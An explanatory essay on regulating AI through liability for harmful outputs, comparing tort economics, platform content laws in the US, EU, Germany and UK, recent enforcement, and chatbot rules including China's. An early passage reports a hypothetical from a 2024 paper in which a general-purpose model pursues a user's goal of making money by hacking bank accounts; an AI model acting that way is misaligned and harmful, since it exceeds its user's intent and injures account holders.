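# Regulating AI through liability for harmful outputs when prohibited behaviours are unspecified

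## Why regulators penalise results when they cannot list the forbidden behaviour

Under liability for harmful outputs, a firm pays when its artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, even if no rule had prohibited that specific behaviour. A harmful output here means text, an image, code or an action, produced by an AI system, that injures someone or breaks a general legal duty. The firm may pay compensation to the victim or a fine to the state. Some governments already penalise online platforms in a similar way when harmful content gets through, and courts have applied the same idea to ordinary accidents for much longer. The usual alternative is for a legislature or an agency to state in advance what firms must do, and then check that they do it.

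*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a company releases a powerful general-purpose model and, some months later, a user gives it an innocent-looking goal, such as making money. The model pursues the goal by hacking into bank accounts, which the user never intended and the developer never predicted. If a regulator had listed forbidden behaviours before the release, the list might well have included writing malicious software at a user's request, but probably not breaking into a bank for a user who only wanted to be richer. The account holders would still have lost their money. The omission matters much less under a general duty to take reasonable care, because a court can still consider whether the developer took sensible precautions against a model that pursues harmless goals by harmful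 means.

### Why the list runs out

A general-purpose model, unlike a lift, has no fixed use. The same system drafts contracts, writes code and answers questions about a rash. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four popular proposals for American AI regulation (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and meets this difficulty more than once. A licensing agency, for instance, would need standards that hold for every application of a model, which are hard to define. There is also no technical consensus on which standards would let an inspector check whether a model is "trustworthy". Fairness alone has several technical interpretations that often conflict. People can overlook the conflict while a proposal is vague, but a drafter who makes it concrete has to choose an interpretation.

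Whether an output is harmful also depends on context. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller is routine information for a nurse but may be dangerous to a person in crisis. In a widely covered 2023 report, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that chatbots had, within an hour, pointed students with no scientific training towards pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues later found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Whether the chatbots' answers were harmful therefore depended on how much they added to what a reader could already find, which nobody can judge from the text alone.

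The comparison also dates quickly, because it concerned the models of 2023. A regulator who had relied on it to leave biology off the list, or on the MIT report to put biology on, would have had to repeat the work for each new generation of models. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a regulator must update its requirements before harm occurs, whereas a court can consider each case afterwards. But they also note that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before any judge rules on them. This weakens their argument, because although liability for harm applies to new behaviour from the first day, firms may wait a long time to learn how much care was enough.

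### The legal terms

An advance rule, such as a speed limit, is a requirement or prohibition that the law sets before the conduct and that the state can enforce even if nobody gets hurt. Lawyers call this *ex ante* regulation. Liability after the event (*ex post*) is a duty to pay damages or a fine because harm has occurred. An open standard, such as "reasonable care", is a legal test whose meaning a court decides case by case, after the conduct.

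Open standards and liability after the event are separate ideas, though they usually appear together. An open standard concerns when the law gets its content, while liability after the event concerns what triggers payment. Police who fine a driver for going at an unreasonable speed on an empty road are applying an open standard, even though no harm has occurred. In *Monitoring and Supervision in the Economic Analysis of Safety and Security*, Visscher similarly sorts legal instruments by when the norm takes shape and by whether private people or the government start enforcement.

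Liability after the event has two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, sets both out in one small model. Let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The aim is to make the total of precautions and expected harm as small as possible:

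*x + p(x)h*

Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its care and the expected harm, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society, *x\**. Under negligence, suppose the court also sets the required care at *x\**. A firm that spends less pays for its accidents, so its expected total cost is at least *x\* + p(x\*)h*, the minimum across all levels of care. A firm that spends *x\** pays only that amount, and spending more gains it nothing, so it also chooses *x\**.

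Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect a firm's decision to offer the product at all. Suppose a chatbot could cause a $1 million injury. The chance of the injury in a given year is 10 per cent with no testing, 4 per cent with $30,000 of testing and 2 per cent with $80,000. Testing and expected injuries together cost $100,000, $70,000 and $100,000 respectively, so $30,000 is the right amount to spend on testing, and the firm will spend it under either form of liability. But if the chatbot is worth only $50,000 a year, the firm would withdraw it under strict liability, because its full cost is $70,000. Under negligence, a firm that has spent the $30,000 owes nothing for the injuries that still happen, so it bears only that cost and keeps the chatbot running.

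Courts also need less information under strict liability, because they have to measure only the harm. Under negligence they must also decide how much care was right and find out how much the firm took, so the standard leaves out any precaution they cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer it might be how seriously the engineers take an odd test result. Strict liability gives a firm reason to take even these precautions, since it pays for the harm if it neglects them. Negligence is nonetheless the dominant form, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably become one of these activities, but courts are generally quite hesitant to add new ones.

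Damages go to the victim, and fines go to the state. The distinction has practical weight because one sum cannot always do two jobs. Courts tend to base damages for a death on the earnings that the person would have had, which produces low figures for children and for the elderly. As insurance for the family this may be about right, Shavell argues, since such a death does not usually create a need for money. As a deterrent it is too small. A fine on top of the damages raises what the firm pays without changing what the family receives. (The state can also fine a firm for breaking an advance rule when nobody has suffered any harm, so the word "fine" alone does not settle which kind of regime one is looking at.)

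### Four ways to regulate a medical chatbot

Suppose a firm offers a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines, and a regulator is choosing between four approaches to it.

| Approach | What it might look like | What the regulator or court must know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of prohibitions | The chatbot must not state a dose for any prescription drug | Which statements are dangerous, and to whom | A nurse gets no answer, while a patient with chest pain reads that it is indigestion, which the list never mentioned |
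| Required internal processes | Doctors review sample conversations before each release, and the firm logs complaints | Which procedures reduce injuries, and at what cost | The firm completes every step and the advice is still bad |
| Measured performance target | A panel of doctors may rate at most 1 in 1,000 answers to set questions as dangerous | What error rate is tolerable, and whether the questions resemble real use | The firm tunes the chatbot to the questions |
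| Liability for harm | The firm pays when a patient follows bad advice and suffers for it | How large the injury was and whether the advice caused it (under negligence, also how much care was right) | The patient never connects the injury with the chatbot |

The economic case for liability is largely that it requires the regulator to know less. Logue (2016) gives the standard version in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*. A regulator who prescribes methods has to know the amount and nature of the harm and the cost and effectiveness of every possible way to reduce it, while one who puts a price on the harm needs to know only the harm. The firm then looks for the cheapest remedy because it wants to pay less. For the chatbot, that could be a better model, a doctor on call or withdrawal from the market, and the regulator does not have to choose. Logue concedes, however, that the harm is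 not necessarily easy to determine.

The best reason to penalise results when nobody can list the forbidden behaviour seems to be that harm is easier to assess after it has happened. Under strict liability, as Shavell notes, the court has to determine only the actual harm. The state could instead tax every conversation by the amount of harm it expects, but somebody would have to estimate that amount for an open-ended system before it had hurt anyone. Not knowing which outputs will do damage is a serious obstacle to writing a list or setting a tax, but a much smaller one to assessing a past injury. The advantage can reverse where harm is hard to trace to its origin.

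According to Logue, scholars broadly prefer prices to commands but disagree about whether the price should be imposed after harm occurs. Logue was replying to Brian Galle, a legal scholar who had defended regulating beforehand. One of Galle's arguments was that myopic people, who give little weight to the future, will not respond much to a penalty years away. Logue doubts that this objection is as strong as Galle suggests, but it may still apply to AI companies in a hurry to release products.

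The economist Donald Wittman framed the choice in 1977 as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Inputs are actions that make harm more or less likely, such as driving fast, and outputs are the harms themselves, such as a crash. The state can monitor how fast everyone drives, or it can wait and penalise the drivers who hit something. The choice depends on what each kind of monitoring costs.

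Wittman's terms can be misleading when applied to AI. A model's output in the engineering sense, such as a sentence or an action, can still be an input in Wittman's sense. For example, a wrong dose shown on a screen harms nobody until someone swallows it. The list of prohibitions is therefore a form of input monitoring, like a rule about internal reviews, even though it covers what the chatbot may produce. The performance target is also input monitoring, although it measures something much closer to the injury. Only liability for harm depends on the injury itself.

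Monitoring inputs costs money every day, whereas monitoring outputs costs money only after harm has occurred, which saves a lot if accidents are rare. But an inspector of inputs can rely on random checks and step in before anyone suffers, while a court can act only after someone has noticed an injury. For the chatbot, the balance could easily differ from one harm to the next. The firm can keep transcripts, so finding a forbidden phrase is cheap, but it is expensive to find out whether a patient in another city took the advice and got worse.

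### How much to write down in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between a rule and an open standard as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must work out the right answer beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each firm has to predict what "reasonable" will mean, probably with a lawyer's help, and each court has to work out the answer afterwards. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often cases arise. Suppose that a rule on how medical chatbots handle drug doses costs $2 million to research and write, and that applying a standard costs $50,000 more per case than applying the rule. After 40 cases, the total costs are equal. If thousands of similar cases arise, the rule is much cheaper. If only three arise and they have little in common, most of the money spent on research went into situations that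 never occurred.

Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they act. He also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its detail, which people often confuse. A legislature can write an intricate rule and a court can apply a standard crudely, even though rules have the reputation for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct.

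AI systems produce both routine and unusual cases. Chatbots probably get constant questions about the dose of a common painkiller, in much the same form, so a specific rule would be worth writing. A model breaking into a bank to make its user rich is a strange and hopefully rare event, so an open standard suits it better. But because a single model can serve a very large number of people, behaviour that nobody had thought of could become routine within months, and someone should then write a rule for it.

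### Four factors that pull in different directions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risky activity, whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. Shavell thought that existing law, broadly viewed, follows these factors sensibly. It uses liability for the typical accident between private parties and direct regulation for many hazards to health and the environment, but the risks AI developers create do not fit clearly into either category.

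The difference between what developers and regulators know mostly favours liability. A developer knows its own training methods, its test results and what a delayed release would cost it, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect significant gaps in information and technical competence between the companies and their regulators. An advance rule leaves the decision to the regulator, which is usually the less informed side. But an agency that collects incident reports from every company, or can read classified intelligence about weapons, may see a danger that no single developer can.

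A firm cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, which is a reason to prefer regulation over liability for the worst cases. Another reason to prefer regulation is that a firm may never be sued for the harm. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played a part.

It is harder to say whether liability or licensing costs less to administer. A licensing office needs staff from the first day, while nobody spends anything on a lawsuit until harm occurs. But proving that a particular model caused a particular loss is expensive, especially when a developer, a company that adapted the model and an internet intermediary all contributed to the product. And if a system does a little harm to each of several million people, separate suits could easily cost more than a regulator would.

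With the factors pointing different ways, a legislature has reason to look at combinations. It can find the theory in a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In this model, firms differ in the harm *h* they might do. Each firm knows its own *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms and must set one standard of care for all of them. That standard is right for the average firm, too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the more dangerous. Liability has a different defect. Victims sue with probability *q*, and a firm with assets *y* can pay no more than *y*, so the firm chooses its care to minimise

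*x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}*

A firm takes too little care whenever *q* is below one or its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. More dangerous firms still tend to take more care than safer ones, which a uniform standard cannot achieve.

In an invented example, two firms with ample assets sell chatbots. One chatbot could do $100,000 of harm and the other $4.9 million. A firm that spends *x* thousand dollars on care reduces the chance of harm to 1 in (1 + *x*). Victims sue one time in four. The social cost in the last column is spending on care plus expected harm, averaged over the two firms.

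| Regime | Care, safer firm | Care, more dangerous firm | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9,000 | $69,000 | $79,000 |
| Liability alone | $4,000 | $34,000 | $99,000 |
| Best uniform rule alone | $49,000 | $49,000 | $99,000 |
| Liability plus a minimum of $9,000 | $9,000 | $34,000 | $96,500 |

Liability and the rule do equally badly on their own here, for opposite reasons. Together they do somewhat better, because the modest minimum brings the safer firm up to its ideal level of care and the threat of suit keeps the more dangerous one well above the minimum. Shavell proves that, unless liability is too weak to matter, the best advance rule is less demanding than it would be alone, because liability already gives firms some reason to take care. If every injurer pays in full, no rule is needed.

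All this assumes that firms know how much harm they might cause. In an extension of the model, Shavell gives the regulator information about risk that the firms lack, and firms that underestimate the danger then take even less care. With general-purpose AI, neither side may start with the better information. In the bank-account case, the developer had not predicted the behaviour, and there is no reason to think an official would have. Somebody has to produce the information by testing the system, and a firm deciding whether to test will consider how the results could affect its legal costs.

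## How platform laws penalise harmful content that gets through

In the 1990s, online platforms faced a similar decision about whether to check what their users posted. In 1991 a federal court in New York compared CompuServe, which did not review the posts on its forums, to a bookshop, and held that it was not liable for defamatory statements it had no reason to know about. Four years later a New York state court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive language. Prodigy could therefore be liable for a defamatory post that its staff had missed, so under the two rulings a platform was legally safer if it did not check posts at all.

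Lawmakers have since tried several other arrangements, which differ mainly in whether they penalise a platform for individual items or for its systems. Liability for a single item penalises a platform for carrying a particular post, image or listing. Under a system-level duty, a platform breaks the law if its processes against harmful content are inadequate, whatever happened to any one post.

Suppose users of a platform publish 10 million posts a day, 10,000 of which are illegal, and the platform catches 98 per cent of the illegal ones and misses the other 200. If the law charged €500 for each missed post, the platform would owe €100,000 a day, even if its filters were good. Under a system-level duty, it would owe nothing for those posts if a regulator found its filters and staffing adequate. But if it gave users no way to complain, it could be in breach even on a day when nobody posted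 anything illegal.

The main European laws poorly fit the common claim that governments fine platforms for harmful content that gets through, although the claim is a fair description of the €500 charge.

| Law | What triggers liability | What the platform must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | For most claims, nothing that a user posts | Nothing | Courts, where an exception applies | Whatever the other law allows |
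| Copyright notice and takedown (US, 1998) | An infringing item that the platform knew about and left up | Remove items promptly after notice, and ban repeat infringers | Copyright owners, in court | $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful |
| NetzDG (Germany, 2017) | A defective complaints procedure or public report | Remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days | Federal Office of Justice | €50 million |
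| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | Poor handling of notices or, for the largest services, poor control of systemic risks | Act on notices; the largest services must also assess and reduce risks | European Commission for the largest services' risk duties, national regulators for smaller services | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) | Poor risk assessment or inadequate safety measures | Assess risks, take proportionate measures and remove illegal content | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

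### American immunity and its exceptions

In 1996, Congress responded to the Prodigy ruling with Section 230 of the Communications Act. Under its core provision, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The U.S. *Senate Report 115-199* (2018) explains that, in practice, services are not liable for what their users create unless someone has violated federal criminal law. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so platforms can moderate without risking the liability Prodigy faced.

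The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, an overview for members of Congress, lists exceptions to the immunity for federal criminal law, intellectual property, some privacy laws and some laws against sex trafficking. The immunity also covers only information that comes from someone else, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers a chatbot's own answers.

In 1997, a federal appeals court decided a case about anonymous posts on America Online (AOL). The posts advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and argued that AOL should at least be liable once he had told it about the posts. The court disagreed, reasoning that if services were liable for posts they had been told about, they would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about. They would also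 have less reason to screen posts themselves, since each problem they found would count as notice and strengthen the next lawsuit.

The second part of this reasoning applies to safety testing, because a firm that is liable for harms it knows about has a reason not to look for them. Section 230 deals with this problem by removing the liability, but that also removes most of the legal pressure to find harmful posts. Platforms still moderate, partly because advertisers and users dislike abuse, but they don't have to show that their moderation works.

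### Notice and takedown

American copyright law adopts the compromise that the court rejected for AOL. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that hosts users' files has a safe harbour, which protects it from liability if it meets stated conditions. When a copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing copy, the platform must promptly remove the copy and notify the uploader. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform must restore the file 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner has gone to court.

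A platform that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour for that item, though the copyright owner must still prove that the platform is liable under ordinary copyright law. Courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A platform can therefore be liable for a single item, but its liability depends on what it knew, so it would pay nothing for the 200 illegal posts in the example until it learned of them.

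Copyright owners have tried to show that platforms knew more than they admitted. Viacom, an entertainment company, sued YouTube over tens of thousands of clips and pointed to evidence that its staff knew infringement was widespread. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that YouTube had to know of specific infringing clips, not just be aware of infringement in general, but that deliberately avoiding specific knowledge could count as having it. The law does not require platforms to monitor uploads, so a platform can still choose not to search for infringement, as long as it does not deliberately avoid finding out about a particular clip it suspects.

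The penalties also favour removal, since a platform that follows the procedure owes the user nothing for taking down a lawful video but could pay heavily for leaving up an infringing one. Congress has nevertheless extended the model beyond copyright. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's request to remove intimate images published without consent, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline.

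### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, was passed in 2017 and applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. It listed existing offences from the Criminal Code, such as incitement to hatred, rather than creating new ones, and set deadlines for networks to deal with complaints about posts that might fall under them. Critics expected the deadlines and the maximum fine of €50 million to make networks delete lawful posts as a precaution.

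The statute, however, penalised networks for failing to maintain an effective complaints procedure, not for each post they missed. Under the Justice Ministry's guidelines on fines, one wrong decision would not normally be enough. Before the Federal Office of Justice could base a fine on the illegality of a post that a network had left up, it had to ask a court to rule on the post.

The best-known fine was for underreporting complaints. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish figures on them every six months. For the first half of 2018, YouTube reported complaints about roughly 215,000 items and Twitter about 265,000, while Facebook reported 1,704. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special NetzDG form, which users had trouble finding, and had left out those made through its ordinary reporting button. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice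 fined it €2 million for giving the public a distorted picture of how much unlawful content people were reporting.

The fine was small for a company of Facebook's size, but it is useful evidence of how such a law works in practice. The regulator compared Facebook's report with the way its complaints system worked and found the report incomplete, so nobody had to decide whether a given post was criminal. In 2022 the regulator fined the messaging service Telegram about €5.1 million, again for procedural failures. Telegram had no proper reporting channel and had not named a representative in Germany who could receive official letters. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

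### The Online Safety Act and the duties that Britain dropped

The British law has the same general structure but covers many more services. Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out what social networks and similar services must do about illegal content. One duty is to use "proportionate measures" in the way the service is designed or run to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content. A service that took such measures and still missed a terrorist video would not have broken this duty.

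"Proportionate" is an open standard, and Ofcom spells out what it means in codes of practice. A provider that follows a code's measures is treated as complying with the corresponding duty, so the codes work as a safe harbour. Woodhouse (2026) notes in *The Online Safety Act*, an overview for Parliament, that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints about content. It can use them only to help judge whether a service is doing enough overall.

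Other laws define what is illegal. *Overview of illegal harms*, from the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, counts more than 130 "priority offences" in the Act, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. Services must look for ways to keep material linked to these offences away from users. Their duties for other illegal content begin when they become aware of it.

The UK government had originally planned to go further. Its *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) included duties to protect adults, and the version that ministers introduced in 2022 applied them to lawful but harmful content. This meant content of a kind that presented a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk and state in their terms of service how they treated such content, but they could have chosen to leave it up.

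Ministers removed these duties in November 2022. They feared that platforms facing very large fines over a vague category would delete lawful posts, and that a future government could extend the list of harmful topics. Opponents also argued that adults should be able to read online what they could lawfully say in the street. The charity Samaritans replied that material about suicide and self-harm is still dangerous after a reader turns 18. In place of the dropped duties, the largest platforms must apply their own terms consistently and offer adults tools to filter what they see. Parliament also made it a crime to encourage serious self-harm, so some of the worst material is now illegal.

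The objection was partly mistaken, because the bill would not have required platforms to delete lawful content. But the fear about incentives was reasonable. A firm that risks losing a tenth of its revenue, and cannot tell where a category ends, will probably read the category more broadly than the drafters intended. Parliament accepted the risk of overly broad readings in the rules that protect children. Services likely to attract under-18s must protect them from listed kinds of lawful content, such as posts that promote eating disorders, and from unlisted content that meets much the same test of significant harm. The Act therefore still applies an open standard to unlisted harmful content, but only on services likely to attract children.

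### The Digital Services Act

The EU combines a takedown rule with system-level duties. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal content it hosts if it does not know about the content and removes it quickly after finding out. If a platform loses this protection, national law determines its liability. The Act also addresses the Prodigy problem. A platform does not lose protection merely because it investigates in good faith, and no government may impose a general duty to monitor. But if a platform finds a specific illegal item while investigating, it knows about that item and must remove it quickly to stay protected.

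Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have more demanding duties. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these duties, and up to 1 per cent for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

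The Act defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so a post can be illegal in one country and lawful in another. Systemic risk is broader and includes harm to public health, elections and users' mental well-being, which lawful content can also cause. A platform that recommends dangerous diets to teenagers might therefore have to change its recommendations even if every post is legal. This is the closest any of the European platform laws comes to penalising unspecified behaviour, though the penalty is for managing the risk badly, and regulators do not have to link the penalty to a particular injury.

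### What regulators have fined firms for

Ofcom imposed its first fine under the Online Safety Act in October 2025, when it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not replying to a request for its risk assessment and its revenue. In December it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks and a further £50,000 for not answering questions. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. None of these decisions required Ofcom to prove that a particular child had seen a particular video.

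By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, reported in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that only two providers had paid. Their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Griffiths explained that most of the early cases concerned small overseas services, some of which had set up their companies deliberately to avoid enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service that keeps breaking its duties, but not one whose only remaining failure is an unpaid fine. Larger firms usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize, so the payment rate is a poor guide to whether Ofcom could collect a fine from a major platform.

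Ofcom has also begun to examine the large platforms. Its *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which opened in October, concerns whether Meta assessed its risks properly. In the same month, X gave Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). In both cases Ofcom is examining how a whole process performs and asking for evidence that a platform might otherwise have no reason to collect.

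The EU fines are much larger. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million because its blue check marks misled users about who had verified an account, its advertising archive was inadequate and it had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. In July 2026 the Chinese-owned marketplace AliExpress received the largest fine to date, €550 million. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as a failure to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. The Commission's preliminary findings a year earlier were about AliExpress's systems, although the reason Stan gives sounds like a penalty for the products that got through. According to those findings, the company had put too few resources into moderation, had failed to enforce its own penalties against traders who repeatedly listed illegal goods, and had left its filters open to manipulation.

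The €200 million fine on Temu, another marketplace, shows more clearly how missed items relate to bad systems. In preliminary findings in July 2025, the Commission criticised Temu for basing its risk assessment on general industry information instead of data about its own marketplace. It also concluded from a mystery shopping exercise, in which buyers pose as ordinary customers, that people were very likely to come across unsafe baby toys and small electronics. Those products were evidence that Temu's assessment had understated the risk, rather than separate offences by Temu under the Digital Services Act.

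After the fine, Temu had to promise better evidence as well as better filters. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted a plan with a risk analysis specific to Temu and "reliable metrics" for judging whether its measures work. Temu will also examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment. Sarah K's review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), likewise describes the year's enforcement as a test of companies' risk assessments.

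The popular summary is therefore wrong about what the law punishes, though partly right about how cases start. Illegal items that get through attract attention and help a regulator prove that a system is weak. Some duties do concern single items. For example, Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a duty to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026). A company also commits a crime if it disobeys a formal Ofcom decision ordering it to remove such content.

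These regimes also specify more than a regulator of general-purpose AI could. Criminal and consumer law mostly lists the forbidden content already, leaving open which precautions are adequate. In Donald Wittman's terms, the regulators are monitoring inputs, here the platforms' precautions, even when they use harmful items as evidence. The regimes therefore provide little experience of charging a firm for each injury and letting it find the cheapest remedy, which was Logue's main argument for liability.

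### From harmful posts to harmful design

American plaintiffs have come closer to that kind of liability by suing over injuries they attribute to a platform's own choices, since Section 230 blocks most claims about users' content. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car crashed at very high speed. One had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast they were going. Two of the families sued Snap, arguing that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the case to continue because the parents' complaint concerned a product Snap had designed and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

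Lawyers for children and schools then applied the argument to features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The first trials reached juries in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had become a heavy user as a child, and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed 70 per cent. A day earlier a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers about children's safety on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts.

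A much larger case, which the states had filed in 2023, went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, and the parties announced a settlement eight days later. The states claimed that Meta had designed features to keep children on Instagram and Facebook, unlawfully collected data from children under 13 and lied about the risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not New Mexico's.

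Under the settlement, Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). A court must still approve the settlement. It does not directly affect the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group.

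Although the case began as a claim about harm, most of the non-financial terms are rules set in advance. Under-18s will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must stop showing them the number of likes and must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. This target measures the system's overall performance, so up to one report in ten can wait longer. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour, presumably because Meta did not want to lose teenage users to competitors with no limit.

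The trials suggest that harm-based liability can apply to behaviour that no statute lists, since no American law had prohibited endless scrolling. In Oakland, jurors heard from current and former Meta employees who had studied how teenagers used tools meant to reduce problematic use. Other companies might respond by doing more research, so that they can fix their products before anyone sues, but liability could also discourage research because the findings might be shown to a jury.

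### Chatbots under the British and European laws

The British Act already covers some chatbots, but which ones it covers has little to do with how dangerous they are. Parliament wrote it for search engines and for services where users share content with one another. As a result, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. Two chatbots could give a suicidal teenager the same answer, and the Act would impose duties only for the one that searched the web. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), called this an "uneven application" of the Act to generative AI in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*.

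The gap affected Ofcom's 2026 investigation of X over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had created. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Crime and Policing Act now lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation, but they have not yet done so. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on December 8 (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026), with regulations to follow in 2027. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf.

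The new power concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate priority offences. The medical chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion would probably still not be covered, because bad advice is not normally a crime. Providers would have to assess the risk of illegal output and take steps to reduce it, and would face the same maximum fine as social networks. The duty would again be system-level, so one illegal answer would not automatically lead to a penalty.

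The EU has brought ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, under the Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk because of its search function. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its developer, OpenAI, had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI must comply with the duties by January 2027.

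It is less clear whether the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which does not necessarily use the web. It argues that this interface may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI might have to assess how a long private conversation affects a user's mental health, even if the conversation contains no search results. If not, the duties could miss much of what people use ChatGPT for. Either way, independent researchers gain rights to request data, which could produce evidence that OpenAI did not commission.

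### China's rules for generated content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 9, the provider is responsible as a producer of online content, so it cannot argue, as a social network might, that somebody else wrote the text. Forbidden content includes material that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, and broader categories such as false and harmful information. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

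The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, enforces the Measures together with other agencies. The Measures set no single maximum penalty because they rely on the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service. An earlier draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that produced illegal content, but the final version left both out.

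A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out how providers should test their models. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, from political content to discrimination and commercial secrets. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

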